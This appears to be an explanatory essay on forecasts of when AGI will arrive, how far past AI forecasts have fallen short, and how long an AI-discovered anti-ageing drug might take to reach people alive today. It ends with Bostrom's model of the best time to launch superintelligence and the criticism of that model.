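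A pseudonymous blogger explains the difference in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An answer of 36% would overstate her belief in rapid progress by more than half. Forecasters who misread the question may have given their own probability instead, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody can now tell which answers reflect which reading of the question.

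The organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the design because they can score a forecast about a future vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair because most of those findings rest on other questions. titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well, even though nobody could score it.

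A commenter on the article separately objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. He put the chance of AI gaining all the abilities it describes by 2030 below one in a thousand, partly because they include household robotics. Forecasters who see this scenario labelled "slow" might take it as the minimum to expect. The objection has become less convincing for research and programming, but it remains reasonable for robots.

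The error doesn't directly affect the forecasts of 85 and 95, because each one assumes that its scenario happens. But it means the 23% figure can't be used to combine them.

### When do they expect AGI?

In the eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, the organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

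The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters give the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

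Company leaders expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his estimate earlier that year was three to five years. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. In November 2026 DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg.

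Different definitions seem to explain only part of this gap. Legg sets a lower bar than LEAP, since by minimal AGI he means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. Forecasts on the site Metaculus give a rough idea of how much a lower bar matters. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that about 1,800 Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. The stricter definition added about five and a half years, far less than the two decades between Legg and the panel.

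Definitions explain even less of the gap with Hassabis. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity. A professional at the 90th percentile could not do that. LEAP also sets conditions on price, commercial release and agreement among panelists, which might delay its date by a few years. But most of the difference must be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Some may also come from timing, because the panel answered about six months before Hassabis and Legg spoke.

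Question wording can shift forecast dates by even more than this. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Researchers who had to name a year for a 50% chance also put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. These gaps suggest that survey dates for AGI are not precise to within a decade.

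Grace and colleagues also asked what would follow once machines could do every task better than people. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. This delay matters more for human enhancement than the date of AGI itself, because a person of 50 might not live to benefit from an acceleration that comes decades later.

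### How good have the forecasts been?

In August and September 2025, LEAP's organisers asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Sceptics on the panel argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, which they thought current AI could not produce.

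In November 2026, about 14 months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, announced "full confidence" in the result. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof has 17 million lines of code and still lacks a complete explanation that people can follow.

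The 10% forecast could still turn out to be right under LEAP's rules. The question depends on a report from the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Several panelists gave low numbers for that reason, but others were doubtful about the mathematics.

One surprise would prove little, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows that there have been many, nearly all in the same direction:

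- The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 94% by September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take a person about three hours. A model reached that level in the spring.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
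- In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium ones.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but people who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

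This is good evidence that LEAP's dates for AGI are too late. The panel has changed its forecasts only a little. Experts who answered both the first and eighth surveys raised their average forecast for AI's impact in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale of technological impact where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

It is much weaker evidence that the lifespan forecasts are too low. The 95-year forecast already assumes rapid AI progress by 2030, so for it to be too low, the panel would have to be wrong about medicine, not AI. Forecasters have also underestimated what AI could do more than how fast it would change the rest of the world. Todd notes that most were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output so far.

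As of October 2026, regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered with AI, so cautious forecasts about medicine have not yet been proved wrong. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected such drugs to account for 1.6% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters, usually the more cautious group, expected 45% in 2040, so some careful people think AI will transform drug discovery by then. They were no more optimistic than the experts about 2030, probably because most drugs approved by then would already have to be in trials.

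Kurzweil's record shows a similar split between computing and medicine. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, when many researchers thought it would take a century or more. That date now looks close to the mainstream view among AI companies. But he also expected bioengineered treatments to have greatly reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, when the two diseases still caused almost half of American deaths. Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or nearly so. But when Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had volunteers grade the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they rated about half of them false and only about a quarter true or weakly true.

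People closer to medicine have made the same mistake. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still train them.

These failures are a reason to forecast AI and medicine separately. Someone who expects AGI ten or fifteen years earlier than LEAP's forecast need not expect every treatment that AGI might help to invent to arrive that much earlier too. The failures don't prove that AI will disappoint again, since none of the earlier optimists had machines that could do research.

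### Where good forecasts are missing

The LEAP surveys closest to the topic of human enhancement are those on science and on the benefits of AI. They covered drugs, deaths from disease and national life expectancy, but not brain implants, embryo selection or mind uploading. Life expectancy is a poor measure of enhancement, because an implant that doubled people's memory would not change it.

Some forecasting questions concern more extreme changes, such as *Will US life expectancy in 2050 be 100 or above?* Reaching 100 by then would require life expectancy to rise by about nine months every year from 2023. Extended in a straight line, LEAP's rapid forecast gives about 85 in 2050, and its slow forecast gives 81. The slow forecast is close to a Social Security Administration projection, quoted by one participant, of 80.0 for men and 83.4 for women, so it is roughly what official statisticians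 expected without any special allowance for AI.

In the best-known forecast about an individual lifespan, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone would reach the age of 150 by 2150. They put the money into an investment fund for the winner's heirs. The disagreement between two informed people suggests that the question is open, but it doesn't provide a probability.

Forecasters could do better with events that are nearer and easier to check. They could estimate when regulators will approve the first speech implant, when a laboratory will grow a working human egg from stem cells, or when a drug will first slow several diseases of ageing in one large trial. The outcomes would be known within years or decades, early enough to show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more trust.

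## When would enhancement reach a person alive today?

Whether a treatment reaches a person alive today before she dies depends on the length of four waits: for capable AI, for a discovery, for clinical trials, and for rollout of the approved treatment to the people who want it. The scenarios below add up these waits for a drug that slows ageing.

| Scenario | Capable AI | Discovery | Trials | Rollout | Drug reaches people |
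|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | about 2026 | 5 to 10 years for all three | | | 2031 to 2036 |
| Middle | 2030 | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2053 |
| Slow | 2050 | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2073 |

The fast scenario uses Amodei's range of 7 to 12 years, counted from 2024. The middle scenario uses roughly the average time from a first human trial to approval, plus round guesses for discovery and rollout. The slow scenario adds the same 23 years to LEAP's median date for AGI, which assumes AGI arrives this century.

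The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows how many Americans would survive to each age at 2023 death rates. Of 100,000 girls born, 95,269 would reach 50 and 71,510 would reach 77, so a 50-year-old woman has a 75% chance of living another 27 years. The table below gives people's age at each date and their chance of being alive, for men and then for women.

| Age in 2026 | 2031 (fast) | 2036 (fast) | 2053 (middle) | 2073 (slow) |
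|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35: 99%, 99% | 40: 97%, 99% | 57: 90%, 94% | 77: 60%, 73% |
| 50 | 55: 97%, 98% | 60: 93%, 96% | 77: 64%, 75% | 97: 4%, 8% |
| 70 | 75: 87%, 91% | 80: 71%, 78% | 97: 5%, 9% | 117: 0%, 0% |

A 30-year-old will probably live to see the drug even in the slow scenario, but a 70-year-old will probably do so only in the fast one. These chances would be somewhat higher if medicine improved in the meantime. If death rates were a quarter lower throughout, a 50-year-old man's chance of reaching 2053 would rise from 64% to 72%, and a 70-year-old man's from 5% to 10%.

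Even people who are alive when the drug arrives may gain little from it if they are old by then. If it halved the speed of ageing from the day a person started taking it, it would add about 25 years to the life of someone who started at 40, 12 years at 57 and only 3 at 77, according to the formula used earlier for the risk of death. For today's 30-year-olds, those are the gains in the late fast, middle and slow scenarios. A treatment that reversed ageing would do far more for people who had to wait.

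### Which waits could overlap?

The waits can overlap, although the scenarios place them end to end. Discovery can begin before AGI arrives, and a company can prepare for rollout during the trials, for instance by negotiating with insurers. People who join a trial and aren't assigned the placebo will also get the drug years early.

If these overlaps cut discovery from eight years to four and rollout from five to two, the middle date would move from 2053 to 2046. A 70-year-old's chance of living to that date would rise to 27% for men and 37% for women. The years spent following patients in trials are much harder to overlap, because each phase normally depends on the results of the one before.

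### Which assumption matters most?

The result depends most on when capable AI arrives. The middle and slow scenarios differ only in that date, which is 20 years later in the slow scenario. This delay reduces the chance that enhancement reaches a 50-year-old woman from 75% to 8%. Halving all three of the later waits would save 11.5 years, little more than half of the 20-year difference.

For someone who already expects AGI by 2028, trials and rollout deserve more attention than the next AI model. An even earlier AGI could save at most two years, while the waits that follow it take 23.

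All three scenarios also assume that there is a drug to find. For someone who gives the discovery only a 50% chance, every figure in the table is halved.

### How long does rollout take?

Five years is a reasonable guess for a well-insured person in a rich country, but most people who could benefit would probably wait longer, judging by three treatments already on sale.

GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, are the closest recent equivalent to a drug that most adults might want. American regulators approved the first for diabetes in 2005 and the best-known one for obesity, Wegovy, in 2021. Wegovy's list price was then about $1,350 a month. Ivy Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 137 million American adults qualify for semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy. In November 2025 the health-policy organisation KFF found that 12% of adults were taking a GLP-1 drug. That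 is about 32 million people, or fewer than one in four of those who qualify.

Other countries have moved more slowly. England's health service approved a similar drug, tirzepatide, for about 3.4 million people. It planned to treat only 220,000 of them in the first three years and allowed up to 12 years for the full rollout. The World Health Organization (WHO) expected that by 2030 GLP-1 drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people worldwide who could benefit.

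Gene therapies cost much more, and some also spread slowly because they are hard to administer. Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, went on sale for sickle cell disease at the end of 2023 for $2.2 million. About 16,000 Americans were eligible, yet by mid-2025 its maker had reported treating only a few dozen people worldwide. Doctors have to collect a patient's cells, send them away for editing, and destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy before they return the cells. Zolgensma, which treats a fatal muscle-wasting disease in small children, costs about as much but takes a single infusion. It reached more than 4,000 children in about five years. Most babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide a treatment as demanding as Casgevy.

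IVF shows how long differences between countries can last. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. Nearly half a century later, IVF accounts for about one birth in ten in Japan, where public insurance has covered it since 2022, and about one in 40 in the United States, where one round often costs $15,000 to $20,000. The gap is partly due to Japanese women having children later. According to the WHO, one round in some countries costs twice what an average household earns in a year.

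A pill against ageing would be easier to deliver than Casgevy, but far more people would want it. At Wegovy's original price, treating all of the roughly 120 million Americans aged 50 and over would cost about $1.9 trillion a year, more than a third of US health spending. At $245 a month, the price that makers of GLP-1 drugs agreed in 2025 to charge Medicare, it would cost about $350 billion a year. Insurers might accept that if the pill also delayed cancer and dementia. Generic versions could lower the price much further once the patents expired.

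If rollout took 15 years instead of five, the middle date would become 2063. A man who is 50 today would then be 87, and his chance of living to see it would be 32% instead of 64%. People in poor countries would probably wait longest, and AI may not make those countries rich quickly. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects growth in developing economies to rise from 4.4% a year to only about 6% by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly.

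### If the strongest AI stays private

Capable AI could also exist for some time before most biologists are allowed to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

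A delay of a few weeks hardly matters next to 23 years, but a restriction lasting years could delay the treatment by the same amount, unless the company that owned the model used it for drug research or let a few laboratories do so.

### Launch now or wait?

In these scenarios, people don't choose when capable AI arrives, but Bostrom treats the date as a choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He asks when people alive today should want a superintelligence launched, if it might kill everyone but might also give them far longer lives. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

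His simplest model, the source of the 97% limit mentioned earlier, has two options, to launch at once or never. The 40 years that people now have left on average is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (just over 30). After a successful launch they would have 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

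(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

Even with a 90% chance that everyone would die immediately, for example, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 140. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis.

### How long to wait

In reality a launch could also come later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the two roughly balance:

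launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%. Falling from 50% to that level would take 9.4 years.

The table shows how the best delay changes with other assumptions, always with risk falling by 10% a year.

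| What counts | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds less value | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

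Discounting, which gives later years less weight, lengthens the delay because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a 3% annual rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The delay is shorter if life after launch is better, because people lose more by waiting.

The best delay is longer when safety research is moderately fast than when it is very slow or very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and only years of life count, the best delay is zero when research removes 1% of the risk each year, 9.4 years when it removes 10%, and 1.7 years when it removes 90%. Very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research removes most of it so soon that a long delay is unnecessary.

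Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military or secret projects, or become permanent.

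The best date also differs from person to person. According to the American life table, a woman of 30 has a 0.09% chance of dying within a year and a man of 70 has a 2.3% chance. She gains from a year's delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points, but he gains only if it lowers the risk by about two points. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster.

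### What if rejuvenation takes decades?

In Bostrom's model, everyone's risk of death falls the moment the launch succeeds. Yet he also writes that medical advances from AI just short of AGI would have to go through long trials and would then take more time to spread around the world. He evidently expects superintelligence to be much faster, but he doesn't model a delay.

Adding the 23 years of discovery, trials and rollout from the middle scenario to his equations gives these limits on the risk for a choice between launching now and never:

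| | Rejuvenation at launch | Rejuvenation 23 years later |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 95% |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 44% | 18% |

The wait makes little difference if all years count equally, because a person who survives it still gains 1,400 years. Together, the wait and discounting cut the limit by more than half. Christiano's estimate of roughly a 50% risk of an AI takeover within three years would fall below the limit for launching in the top row but above it in the bottom row, though a takeover might not kill everyone. The 97% figure is much less robust than it looks, because most of it comes from counting a year in the thirteenth century of someone's life as fully as next year.

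In the model, everyone also gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, the average remaining life of people now alive would rise by about four hours. For anyone certain not to get the treatment, a launch with no other benefit isn't worth even a 1% risk of death.

### Future people, and what people want besides years

Critics most often objected that the model counts only people who already exist. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, an argument Bostrom himself helped make famous.

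Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. A commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best delay is 8 months, which leaves people with 1,120 expected years. Those willing to accept 1,008 could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%, compared with about 19% at 8 months. That sacrifice seems small, and it makes the case for haste look fragile.

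People also want things other than a longer life. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues in economic terms that, to a purely selfish person, dying alone and dying along with everyone else are equally bad. For a parent, her children's survival partly makes up for her own death, but nothing makes up for extinction in that way.

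How much most people care about the distant future is uncertain. One defender of the paper cited Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the simplest way do not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Falling birth rates and slow action on climate change might also suggest that people care little about the distant future. But someone who cares little about people in the year 3000 can still care a great deal about a grandchild born in 2040, and the model leaves out both.

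In reply to several of these points, Bostrom says he would not endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying one part at a time is useful. His earlier papers focused on future generations in the same way. He says concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's elderly parents favours an earlier one. He adds that few people understand how the world works now, and that AI might help them understand it better.

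### Who gets to decide?

These replies don't satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", an argument that advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one about future generations for later.

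Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Accepting Bostrom's view of the odds wouldn't remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon must ask the patient even when an operation seems worth the risk. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to weigh a life of 1,000 years against even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030.

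Bostrom had said much the same about surgery in answer to Kulveit. The patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it, and the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. He also says in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the calculations, whose assumptions are clear. It is less convincing for the surgery comparison, because a patient risks only his own life, and because Bostrom calls the comparison "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it holds only if future people don't count.

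### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for haste depends on people dying soon without superintelligence. If medicine could slow ageing first, they could wait longer. He imagines being confident that, even without AGI, age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to put off launching AGI for 50 years while safety research continued, because most people could still expect to be alive at the end. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be about the same as their current risk over less than ten.

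A smaller advance, such as halving the risk of death at every age, would also help. By his formula, it would lower the danger level at which to launch from 19% to 10%. If the danger started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would grow from 9.4 years to about 15. People who strongly discount the future would still not want to wait very long, because they would be impatient for a better life as well as a longer one.

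One commenter complained that Bostrom admits such a breakthrough would change his conclusions but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible, when the AI available for medical research would be most capable.
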